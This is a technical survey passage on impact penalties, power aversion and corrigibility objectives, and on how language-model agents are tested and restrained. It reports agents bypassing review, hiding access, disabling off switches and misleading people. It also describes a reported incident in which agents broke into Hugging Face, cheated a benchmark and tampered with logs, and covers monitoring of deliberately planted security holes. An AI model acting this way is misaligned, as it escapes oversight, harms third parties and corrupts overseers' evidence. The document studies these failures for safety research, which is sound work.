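### Setting the penalty weight

Every version needs a value for $\lambda$. Turner starts with a weight so heavy that the agent does nothing, then gradually lowers it. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that this method might take an agent straight from useless to dangerous, and Turner worked out a condition that rules this out.

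Give each plan a utility $u$, which is how highly the designers' flawed reward rates it, and an impact $i$, which is its total penalty before weighting. The agent chooses the plan with the highest $u - \lambda i$. Suppose it has three options:

| Plan | Utility | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A reasonable plan | 0.4 | 1 |
| A catastrophic plan that the reward overrates | 1 | 10 |

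When $\lambda$ is above 0.4, the agent does nothing. Between 0.4 and 0.067 the reasonable plan is best, and below 0.067 the catastrophic plan is best. The top of the useful range is six times the bottom, so designers who start above 0.4 and keep halving $\lambda$ are certain to land inside it. They will see the agent follow the reasonable plan before $\lambda$ is low enough for the catastrophic one, and they can stop there.

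If the catastrophe had an impact of only 1.5, there would be no useful range of weights. As the designers lowered the weight, the catastrophic plan would become better than doing nothing at 0.67, before the reasonable plan did, and it would remain the best plan at every lower weight. The agent's first action would therefore be catastrophic, however carefully the designers lowered the weight.

The method therefore works only if the measure gives every catastrophe a much greater impact than the reasonable plans. Turner proved a general version for any finite set of plans with utilities between 0 and 1. If every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility, a satisfactory plan is sure to appear by the time designers lower the penalty's weight to a certain value, and they can lower it to a third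 of that value without reaching a catastrophe. They don't need a list of all the plans, or any idea of how badly the reward overrates the catastrophic ones.

They do need a safe starting value, because the condition only guarantees a ratio. A first guess of $\lambda = 1$ could already be below the useful range. Turner suggested starting with a weight that allows about as much impact as it takes to make one paperclip, and relaxing it in steps of that size.

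Naiff and Goel doubt that designers can assume a smooth path from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective". They add that people may not notice when the agent has left the safe range, because it may foresee long-term effects that they don't. Turner's condition answers the first doubt if the tenfold gap exists. But nobody can verify the gap plan by plan, and Turner conceded that the case for it would be informal. The gap also has to exist in the agent's own estimates, so it could disappear if a false belief leads the agent to underestimate a plan's impact.

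In the SafeLife experiments, the researchers instead raised the weight steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has learned the task settles for doing nothing. With a final weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. Starting with a light penalty is harmless in a game, but it leaves the agent least restrained when it knows least, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can make serious mistakes during training. Turner's theorem describes an agent that can already plan well, so an agent that is still learning may need the opposite schedule.

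*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids choosing a fixed weight by raising it after each observed failure and lowering it after safe actions. AUP also remains part of larger designs, such as the one Nayebi proposes in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Turner told AXRP that by 2021 he had become less hopeful about the method for very capable systems, partly because he expected competing firms to keep loosening the limit.

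### When a second agent helps the first

AUP measures what one agent can do. Stuart Armstrong found that help from a second agent affects the two halves of the penalty differently.

Let $v_k(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ be how well goal $k$ turns out when the first agent follows policy $\pi_A$ and the second follows $\pi_B$. The second agent responds to the first according to some rule $\sigma$, so the most that the first can achieve by its own choices is the maximum of $v_k(\pi_A, \sigma(\pi_A))$. This is the ability that AUP measures. What the two could achieve if both pursued goal $k$ is at least as great:

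$$\max_{\pi_A,\,\pi_B} v_k(\pi_A,\pi_B) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi_A} v_k\big(\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)\big)$$

This holds because every pair of policies on the right is also available on the left, and adding more pairs can't lower the maximum.

Suppose the ability at goal $k$ under the inaction baseline is 0.5. If AUP measures the first agent's ability as 0.3, the pair's ability is at least 0.3. The true loss is then at most the measured loss of 0.2, so a penalty on lost ability can be too large but not too small. But if AUP measures the first agent's ability as 0.6, the pair's ability might be 0.9. The measured gain is then 0.1 and the true gain is 0.4, so a penalty on gained ability can be far too small.

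AUP penalizes the absolute value of changes in what the agent can achieve, so it discourages the agent from becoming either too weak or too strong. When there is a helper, the constraint against becoming too weak still holds, but the one against becoming too strong may not. Armstrong remarked that a low-impact agent ought to have the reverse.

Some limit on gains remains. The two agents' actual result on goal $k$ comes from one of the pairs on the right-hand side of the inequality, so it can't exceed the baseline by more than the measured gain. In the example, they might be capable of 0.9, but they won't achieve more than 0.6 as long as the helper keeps to its rule. This limits what they do with their power but doesn't measure the power itself. That may be enough for side effects, but a limit on power is supposed to cover what an agent could do, including after something has gone wrong.

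The result is a problem for Turner's last version, which kept only the half that a helper can weaken. Turner argued that using the agent's own goal should make up for this, since an agent would have little reason to lower its measured ability at $R$ if that also made it worse at $R$. Armstrong answered that the difficulty remains whenever an agent can restrict its own future choices, because its attainable utility depends on which choices it has left. Turner basically agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. He was not discouraged, because several earlier objections thought fatal to AUP had turned out to apply only to particular design choices. But he acknowledged that this one had survived all his revisions, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix.

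Penalties that count only losses, such as relative reachability, fare better in Armstrong's analysis. But an agent can still gain power through a helper, and Naiff and Goel argue that this gain weakens these penalties too. With the same numbers, if an agent's ability at a goal has risen from the baseline of 0.5 to 0.9, it can destroy something worth 0.4 to that goal and the measured loss is zero.

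## Designs that keep the two goals apart or derive both from a third

Turner designed AUP to prevent side effects and had to revise nearly every term in it before it was suitable for limiting power. Instead of making one penalty do both jobs, a designer can give each restraint its own place in a list of objectives. A designer can also leave both off the list and give the agent a deeper aim that should produce them, such as preserving people's ability to correct it.

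### Power aversion as a problem of its own

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, list twelve research problems that bear on catastrophic risk from AI. The list includes power aversion but not side effects. Work on power aversion aims to make models avoid power, or at least avoid gaining more than they need. Hendrycks and Mazeika give it the highest rating for importance and neglectedness, and a middling one for tractability.

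"More than they need" is a different standard from a comparison with a no-op, because what an agent needs depends on its job. A robot needs the administrator's key to run the office network but not to tidy desks. The standard can also apply to power that an agent already holds, which a penalty on power gain mostly doesn't cover. For example, the health assistant's designers would have to explain why it needed to reach every household in a country.

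Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that other models could predict, before an agent starts a task, what types of power the agent will need and how much. An agent that took control in a hundred small steps would eventually exceed an allowance based on this prediction. But someone has to judge what a task requires, and the allowance for an ambitious task could be dangerously large. People also have a reason to set generous allowances, since systems that acquire power are often more useful.

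A robot could stay within its allowance and still break every vase in the office. The closest match on the list is probably moral decision-making, which covers teaching models to understand and apply ethical principles. This division fits Turner's view that designers can limit power without specifying human values but can't fully limit side effects without specifying them.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

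Nayebi does put low impact on the list, along with access to the off switch. The design starts from a game with one round, in which a human and an AI assistant each see only part of the situation. The assistant can send a message, and then it has three options. It can act immediately, which disables its off switch, it can propose the action and wait, or it can shut itself down. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches it off. The assistant's score has five terms, in order of priority:

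| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting immediately or shutting itself down |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary functions |
| Task | Between $-B$ and $B$, depending on the outcome |

The low-impact term adapts AUP to an assistant that can't see the whole state:

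$$\text{BeliefAUP} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b_\varnothing}[u_i(S)] - \mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}[u_i(S)]\Big|$$

Here $b'$ is what the assistant believes about the state after its action, $b_\varnothing$ is what it would believe if it had done nothing at that step, and each $u_i$ gives a state a value from 0 to 1. The 2025 version of the paper defined $b_\varnothing$ as the assistant's belief before it acted, which would have penalised the assistant for changes other people made in the meantime. The same fault led an agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt. The version published in 2026 uses the stepwise-inaction baseline instead.

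The design therefore has separate terms for low impact and switch access, but none for power itself. The switch term protects only people's access to the switch, and it has the same form as the impact penalty with a single auxiliary function. Nayebi argues that the assistant would still have no reason to accumulate options, because a diverse set of auxiliary functions would penalise it for doing so.

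That depends on which functions the designers choose. Ordinary AUP compares how well the agent *could* do at each auxiliary goal, whereas this formula compares the functions' values in the states the assistant expects. If one function records whether the staff have received a message, copying the administrator's key leaves it unchanged. The copy would count only if a function recorded whether the robot was *able* to message the staff. One of Nayebi's examples does concern an ability, namely whether anything in the environment could still switch the assistant off within a given number of steps. But the proofs don't require any particular functions, so they don't guarantee a limit on power.

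### Can the ranked terms be traded?

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five terms, so in principle it could accept a loss on one in return for a gain on another. Nayebi prevents this by keeping the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ far enough apart. As well as falling in order, they must satisfy:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

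The first condition covers acting without approval. An assistant that acts immediately loses $2\alpha_1$ and can gain at most $2\alpha_3$ on truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ on impact and $2B\alpha_5$ on the task. The right-hand side is half of that maximum gain. The second condition makes the same comparison for lying. In the third, $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest impact penalty that counts as a violation, and the loss from even that penalty must exceed the most the assistant could gain on the task.

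Nayebi proves that, under these conditions, the best policy in the one-round game is to wait for approval, leave the switch as it is, tell the truth, and keep the impact penalty at zero. The assistant considers the task only after meeting these requirements. This is an advantage over ordinary AUP, where a large enough task reward outweighs any fixed penalty weight. Designers also don't have to rely on the impact measure to keep the off switch working, so a flaw in one term doesn't necessarily disable the other.

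The protection is weaker for impacts smaller than $|c_{\min}|$. Suppose $B$ and $\alpha_5$ are both 1 and $|c_{\min}|$ is 0.1, so $\alpha_4$ must be above 20, and the designers choose 21. They use 30 auxiliary functions, as in the AUP gridworlds, and one of them records whether the vase is intact. Breaking the vase changes the average by 1/30, so the assistant receives a penalty of 0.7. It can gain up to 2 from the task, so a plan that breaks the vase may be worth proposing.

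To remedy small penalties, Nayebi suggests either rounding each one up to a multiple of some fixed amount or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up would protect the vase, but it would also treat trivial changes as violations and might leave the assistant with few acceptable plans. Ignoring small penalties lets the assistant work, but many ignored changes can add up.

A false belief can also make a penalty small, as it did when the factory robot mistook a working lathe for a broken one. Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could estimate the baseline, which would help if they didn't make the same mistake as the robot.

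A further theorem covers games with many rounds and assistants whose terms and planning are slightly wrong. It puts an upper bound on the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or has an impact. That list doesn't separately include damage to the off switch, so designers would also have to include it among the auxiliary functions. The theorem also assumes that any agent the assistant creates inherits the same five terms, which addresses the worry that an agent could get around its limits by building a second machine.

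However, the theorem applies only to a very impatient assistant. It requires the safety margin for each term to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is $\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. The margin for low impact is $|c_{\min}|\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$, which is less than $\alpha_4$. Since the first three weights are all larger than $\alpha_4$, $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$. The requirement therefore implies

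$$\alpha_4 > 8\alpha_4\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

and this is true only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below one ninth. Widening the gaps between the weights doesn't help, because $B_{\max}$ grows too. The factory robot had a reason to take the master key only when $\gamma$ was above one half, so the guarantee covers agents too impatient to want the key in the first place. The design might still work for a more patient agent, but this theorem doesn't show that it would.

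### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training AI models to have a single overriding goal rather than a list. The goal is to empower a designated person or group, the principal, to guide, correct and control the model. Other desirable behaviour should follow from this goal. The model would protect itself only to remain useful to the principal, and would stop doing so if told to shut down. It would acquire resources only when the principal directed it to, and only for the principal. The proposal builds on a framework that Harms published in 2024.

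The proposed training material consists of short stories labelled as corrigible or not, several of which concern side effects. In one, an agent finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether the principal left it that way deliberately. The principal can reopen the door if closing it was a mistake, but nobody can unspoil the food if leaving it open was. The agent therefore closes the door and tells the principal. Low impact follows from corrigibility here because a person can't correct an irreversible mistake.

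The derivation is less convincing in another story, where the agent borrows a dictionary to learn English and then returns it to the shelf. Potham and Harms admit that it isn't obvious how returning the book affects the principal's ability to correct the agent. Their explanation is that the agent is naturally conservative and tries to avoid unexpected effects. That caution may be sensible, but here it looks like a second goal added to the first.

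Both restraints also depend on what the principal wants. In a third story, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms label this *not* corrigible, because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's control. By the same reasoning, an office robot told by the administrator to copy every key in the building should check that the administrator understands the risks and then copy the keys. Such an agent could accumulate a great deal of power on someone else's behalf without seeking any for itself.

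They see this danger and call for certification of principals, audits, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions even when the principal orders them. Such limits would have to come from outside the single goal, and would restore some of the separate restraints that the goal was meant to replace.

The proposal is a research agenda without experimental results. Its most hopeful idea is that a nearly corrigible model would help its principal make it more corrigible, so small errors in training would shrink. The authors propose testing whether corrigibility persists in models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. They also propose testing whether models try to acquire resources, which would directly check whether restraint about power follows from the goal.

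### Making human power the goal

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham give the agent no task at all. It tries to increase what people can achieve, without guessing which goals they actually have. For each person $h$, the measure is:

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{2}$$

$V_h(s,g)$ is the agent's estimate of the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ from state $s$ if they tried, allowing for human error and for what the agent and other people will do. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable choices count for more than gambles. Someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of achieving each of four goals has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14)$, or 0 bits. POWER, by contrast, averages what an ideal planner could achieve.

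The agent then combines everyone's power in a way that favours people who have little. Before a final adjustment that evens out power over time, its reward at each step is $-\sum_h 2^{-W_h}$. If a person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, their term in the sum goes from −0.5 to −1. No one else with at least 1 bit can offset this loss, however much power they gain. The agent favours actions with better long-term results but doesn't always take the best one, partly in case the measure has missed something important.

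Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of cautious behaviour from this. The agent commits to responding predictably to instructions, since people can use it better if they know what it will do. It asks for confirmation before an irreversible action, because people can't change their minds afterwards. In one model, where a fairly patient person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the agent asks twice more before it obeys. In a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from most of the map, the agent learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, open the door and step aside.

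The measure gives the agent some reason to avoid side effects, because a broken vase puts at least one goal out of someone's reach. But gains elsewhere can make up for the loss. If two people each have many options, the agent may take one option from the first to give two to the second. An impact penalty that counts losses goal by goal would still penalize the agent for that lost option.

Restraint on the agent's own power is weaker still. In one of the paper's examples, an agent opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls a different part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches, and only the agent can read the rest. Suppose each box has ten switches and people can read four. The agent hands over those four and opens the next box immediately, because handing over switches that people can't use would waste time. After five boxes, people control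 20 parts of the world and the agent controls 30.

At first the agent has no reason to use its switches. But if the next box opens only after it has flipped them all, it will do so without knowing how anyone wants those parts of the world to be. A strict limit on power gain would keep the boxes shut and leave the person with no switches. So to increase people's power, the agent may have to gain more power than they do.

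The same objective can give the agent a reason to keep its off switch out of reach. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who can achieve 100 goals with the agent's help and fewer without it. At each step, the person has a 1% chance of using a pause button and a 1% chance of using a destroy button, if the agent has enabled them. The agent never enables the destroy button, because its destruction would end its help permanently. It normally enables the pause button, but disables that too if the person could achieve only about one goal without its help. The agent would therefore be hardest to stop when people had come to depend on it completely.

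The agent might also mislead people. In another example, two people do better overall when both cooperate, but each will cooperate only if they expect the other not to. The agent therefore has a reason to give both of them that false expectation. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this would be undesirable, as they do with refusing to be paused. But a person who acts on beliefs the agent planted seems to have lost some control that the formula doesn't measure.

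### When helping one person disempowers another

It matters a great deal whose power the agent increases. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that serve one user while a bystander shares the space. Each 5×5 gridworld contained walls, boxes that the assistant could shift, and two people trying to reach goal squares that kept moving. Some assistants tried to increase the user's empowerment, defined here as how much the user's actions influence what happens over the next three steps. Others inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it.

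The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Serves the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
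| Also freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal square, and others blocked a passage. The goal-serving assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly, probably because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that increased the user's empowerment planned for a bystander who moved at random, so it had less reason to stop the bystander.

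The most capable assistant did the least harm to the bystander under one objective and the most under the other. Limiting the assistant's power would therefore not have reliably protected the bystander's power, though it would have prevented the freezing.

An impact penalty could miss much of this harm as well. Yang and colleagues point out that AUP measures the agent's own abilities, so an assistant that can move a box at any time loses almost nothing by leaving it in the bystander's way. In some layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need that square. The researchers counted this as a loss because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed the bystander, but compared with a no-op, the assistant had no impact.

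Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Heitzig and Potham's measure would also count the bystander, and give extra weight to whichever person had less power. But an agent that uses either objective has to know whom it affects and what each person can do, which is far harder in a city than on a grid of 25 squares.

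## How language-model agents are tested and restrained on each

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, such as one that edits a file or sends an email. Turner and colleagues calculated exactly what an agent in a gridworld could achieve on 30 auxiliary goals, but a company's computer network has too many states for that calculation. Researchers instead decide in advance which tool calls count as failures, then watch the calls the agent makes. Some researchers count damage to other people's work, and others count the access an agent acquires.

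### Damage by agents that stay within their permissions

An agent can do harm without gaining any new permission. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had two agents work on a shared codebase. Each can edit only the files it owns and has to ask a reviewer for any other change. One agent, the requester, always needs a change to a file that belongs to the other, the owner. The owner can finish its own tasks alone. After two practice tasks, the reviewer stops answering. The platform still lets the owner edit its file for the requester, but the edit bypasses the review. The researchers call such an edit a favour. In the basic test, they never asked the agents to help each other, and the owner earned no points for doing so.

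In half of the remaining tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, but a more careful change does not. For example, the requester may need pages of up to 1,000 items when the limit is 100. The owner can raise the limit for every service in the company, which breaks one of them, or add a separate limit for the requester.

Choudhury and colleagues tested four models from different companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The owner did a favour in 47% of tasks. Where harm was possible, 43.7% of favours broke something that belonged to an absent team. At most 1.4% of Claude's favours caused harm, compared with 25% to 75% for the other three models.

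The researchers then tried several restraints on GPT-6 Luna, each in 200 tasks where harm was possible. Under one restraint, both agents lost 10 points for every failed test of an absent team's service, the same number an agent earned for passing one of its own tests. With this penalty, the share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

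| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report of earlier damage, no penalty | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Report that also identifies the exact cause | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, while harmless ones became more common. The agents seem to have switched to a careful change more often than they stopped helping. Reports of earlier damage worked almost as well without any penalty, so much of the harm probably came from owners that did not know who else relied on a file. However, the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because agents under the penalty also learned after each task how many of the absent teams' tests had failed.

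This penalty is cruder than an impact measure such as AUP because it covers only damage that a test detects. The designers had to know which services mattered and write tests for them. A penalty for breaking vases has the same gap, since it doesn't discourage a robot from damaging electrical sockets.

Another restraint was closer to a limit on power. The researchers told each agent to make only the changes its own task needed, which resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard of no more power than a job requires. Favours fell from 86% of tasks to zero, which ended the harm they caused, but the requester now failed every task. In a smaller test, the researchers kept the reviewer available throughout, and favours again fell to zero while the requester passed 93% of its tests. Providing an approved way to get the change made therefore did more good than either restraint, though it depends on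 a reviewer who answers and judges correctly.

A harmful favour has high impact but gives the file's owner no new power, since the owner could already edit the file. The requester may gain power even though its permissions stay the same, because a willing owner lets it bring about changes it could not make alone. A measure based only on each agent's permissions would miss this gain, much as AUP can miss a gain in power when a second agent helps the first.

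### Tools whose effects nobody can undo

The owner can usually put a setting back, but nobody can unsend an email. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a test called EffectWorld in which every tool has a label for its effect:

| Label | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates something from the information it receives |
| Read | Looks at stored information without changing it |
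| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back, such as deleting data, contacting people or spending money |

The agent must propose each destructive call and wait for the user to agree. It must also read information before changing it, and must not repeat a call if doing so would duplicate its effect, such as placing the same order twice. A checking program replays the agent's calls and compares them with the labels. The program fails any task in which the agent changed something unrelated to the goal, so it tests for side effects as well as missing confirmations.

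Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on examples of careful work with 18 office tools, then tested them on 17 online-shopping tools the models had never seen. With the office tools, the first trained version of Qwen3-4B solved 99% of new tasks, up from 53%. The untrained model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks, and the trained version made none.

The caution did not carry over to the shopping tasks. Two trained versions solved 79% and 83% of them, compared with 74% before training, but they made 37 and 24 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, compared with 7 for the untrained model. When the task was to buy something, the trained models often paid without asking.

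This is probably because the models never saw the labels, only each tool's name and description. They seem to have learned to ask before using particular office tools, not before doing anything irreversible. The researchers therefore trained another version with the labels written into the descriptions and some tools renamed. It made 19 unconfirmed destructive calls, down from 24 but still almost three times as many as the untrained model.

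In terms of the earlier model of error and power, training made the agent better at using unfamiliar tools but raised the rate of one kind of serious mistake, from about one in 78 tasks to one in 23 for the better of the two versions. These models have at most 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. But developers of a larger model could easily miss the same fault if they tested it only on the tools they had trained it with.

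The labels describe changes to the world, so they are poorly suited to detecting power gain. A tool that displays an administrator's password counts only as a "read" tool because it changes nothing. An agent could collect every password in a company this way without asking anyone and still satisfy all the rules about confirmation and repeated changes.

### Limiting power by taking tools away

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) treats collecting passwords as power-seeking. Its system, also called SafeMCP, runs on the server that supplies an agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. Before each step, the agent requests a list of available tools, and SafeMCP hides the ones it predicts will lead to disaster.

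Wang and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as the set of actions available to it there. From all the actions $\mathcal{A}$, the ideal system would leave the agent this set:

$$\Phi^*(s) = \{a \in \mathcal{A} : P(s' \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s,a) = 0\}$$

Here $s'$ is the state after action $a$. The set $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ contains every catastrophic failure and every state from which all available actions lead to one. In practice, SafeMCP uses a language model to predict what each tool call will do. It then hides tools that look dangerous in the predicted state, and blocks the call if that state is itself unsafe.

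Unlike a penalty on power gain, the formula excludes an action because it leads to harm, however much it would add to the agent's abilities. In the paper's main example, an agent gets into an administrator's account to complete a task, then disables the firewall to keep its access. When SafeMCP hides the tool that disables the firewall, the agent opens only the network ports it needs. It still has the administrator's account, which a strict limit on power gain would have kept it from entering.

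SafeMCP lets an agent reach powerful positions and relies on detecting each dangerous step that follows, but its predictions can be wrong. In one case, it did not detect that a search for a guest had returned an ambiguous result, so it left the email tool available. Its second check then stopped the agent from sending private access records to the wrong person. If that check had made the same mistake, the agent could have sent them.

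The researchers also built PowerSeeking Bench, a set of 112 tasks with 80 invented tools. The instructions put efficiency ahead of safety, and each task contains an obstacle, such as a refusal of permission. The agent can report the obstacle, or get around it by gaining access and then use that access to do something harmful. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, SafeMCP raised the share of tasks without a risky action from 37% to 92%, and the share completed as intended from 17% to 35%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share without a risky action rose from 50% to 88%, and the share completed as intended from 13% to 19%. A filter called Qwen3Guard, which ends the task when it detects danger, prevented every risky action by GPT-4o-mini but let it complete only 5% of tasks. Both agents use models from 2024, so the scores are better evidence about the method than about current agents.

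The benchmark sorts its tools into eight categories of power-seeking risk, including "irreversible modification". The table shows four of the tools, with EffectWorld's definitions applied to them for comparison.

| Tool | Category in PowerSeeking Bench | Label in EffectWorld's terms | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a secret key | Credential access | Read | Low impact, large power gain |
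| Rent a cluster of processors | Resource acquisition | Destructive, because it spends money | Modest impact, large power gain |
| Disable the firewall | Defence evasion | Write | High impact, some power gain |
| Delete records | Irreversible modification | Destructive | High impact, little power gain |

An agent that deletes a customer archive to free disk space gains almost no power, but this classification would count the deletion as power-seeking. Wang and colleagues report one safety score for all eight categories together, so the rise from 37% to 92% could mean that the agent took less access, made fewer irreversible changes, or both. The result is good evidence that hiding tools can prevent harmful sequences of actions, but only weak evidence about either safety goal alone. The tasks could provide better evidence about each goal if the researchers scored the step that gains access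 separately from the step that does the damage.

SafeMCP also reduced accidents, which supports the idea that limiting what an agent can do limits the harm from its mistakes. On ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks where harm comes from vague instructions and misunderstandings, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety score from 42% to 99% and lowered its completion rate from 25% to 22%. The researchers trained SafeMCP with tools from ToolEmu, though not with the test tasks. On a benchmark with unfamiliar tools, the safety score rose less, from 31% to 78%.

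### A penalty that adjusts its own weight

Hiding a tool removes an option completely, whereas AUP only makes it less attractive. AUP is hard to apply to a language-model agent because someone has to estimate attainable utilities. Overman and Bayati keep the form of its penalty but replace those utilities with scores from any group of overseers:

$$\Delta = |q_1(a) - q_1(a_0)| + \dots + |q_N(a) - q_N(a_0)|$$

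The baseline action $a_0$ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing, and $q_i(a)$ is the score that overseer $i$, one of $N$, gives action $a$. An overseer can be a smaller language model that reads the proposed action. The agent takes the action with the highest utility after subtracting $\lambda\Delta$. The weight then changes according to what happened:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

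The loss $\ell_t$ measures how bad the outcome was, from 0 to 1. Designers choose $\alpha$, the average loss they will tolerate, and $\eta$, the speed of adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a loss above $\alpha$ and less cautious after a loss below it.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first $t+1$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

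Here $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight, and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough that the agent always takes the baseline action. The proof works because the weight tracks the running total of how far losses have exceeded $\alpha$. Once the weight passes $\bar\lambda$, the agent takes the baseline action, which causes no loss, and the weight starts to fall. The weight can never rise far above $\bar\lambda$, so the total excess loss is limited and the average excess shrinks over time. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3, $\lambda_0$ is 0 and $\eta$ is 0.3, the average loss can exceed $\alpha$ by at most 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000.

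The result holds even if an opponent chooses the situations the agent faces. But it assumes that the baseline action is always harmless, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that someone observes the loss after each step. Overman and Bayati also prove weaker versions for delayed or noisy observations.

The researchers tested the method on an agent that wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, they secretly told the agent to put a security hole in the most thorough patch. A weaker model reviewed every patch ten times, each time alongside four random files from the project. When the method did not use the reviews, it chose a patch with a deliberate hole for 55% of the problems and solved 29% of them. With $\alpha$ at 5%, it chose such a patch for 5.0% and solved 14.3%. Always choosing the quickest patch would have solved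 12.0% with no deliberate holes, so the method at this setting lost almost all the benefit of the more thorough patches.

Whether the method measures impact, power or something else depends on what the overseers score. If they score attainable utilities for a varied set of goals, $\Delta$ is the unscaled AUP penalty and counts both gains and losses in the agent's abilities. In the software test, the overseers rated how clean or suspicious a patch looked, so $\Delta$ measured a difference in apparent suspicion. Because the formula uses absolute values, it would also penalise a patch that looked safer than the baseline.

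The guarantee covers only the loss that designers choose to count. If they count only damaged files, an agent that copies an administrator's key causes no counted loss, and the weight falls. With $\eta$ at 0.3 and $\alpha$ at 0.05, each step without a counted loss lowers the weight by 0.015, so an agent that quietly collected access would face a weaker restraint with each step. Counting unauthorised access as a loss would correct this if someone detected the access.

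The guarantee also does not limit how harmful the worst mistake can be. The loss cannot exceed 1, so a broken vase and an erased archive may count equally. Overman and Bayati say that a limit on the long-run average is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, and they recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

### Agents that took access they had not been given

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, used the board in the week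 from 7 July. Within four hours, agents had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

The agents' actions belong in different places in the two-by-two table of impact and power gain. Posting on the message board had little direct impact, but it increased the agents' power by letting those in separate sandboxes use one another's discoveries. Breaking into another company's systems is a large power gain. It also has a high impact by any measure that counts the victim's loss of control, even if the intruder changes no files. Successful tampering with logs would have a high impact because it could deprive investigators of evidence. It would add little to what an agent could do directly, though it could help the agent avoid correction.

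A penalty only for damage to files would not have covered the message board, whereas a limit on power gain could have applied before the hack began. That limit would have had to cover the agents as a group, because each agent gained only the ability to read and write messages, and the value of that ability depended on how many others were using the board. The agents in the favours study also helped one another get around a safeguard, but they stayed within their permissions, so a system that checked only permissions would have detected the hack but not the favours.

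### Side effects in OpenAI's written rules

Developers also give agents rules in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists preventing serious harm to users and others among its aims. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the reasoning behind it, says that an agent given incomplete instructions should fill in the missing details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

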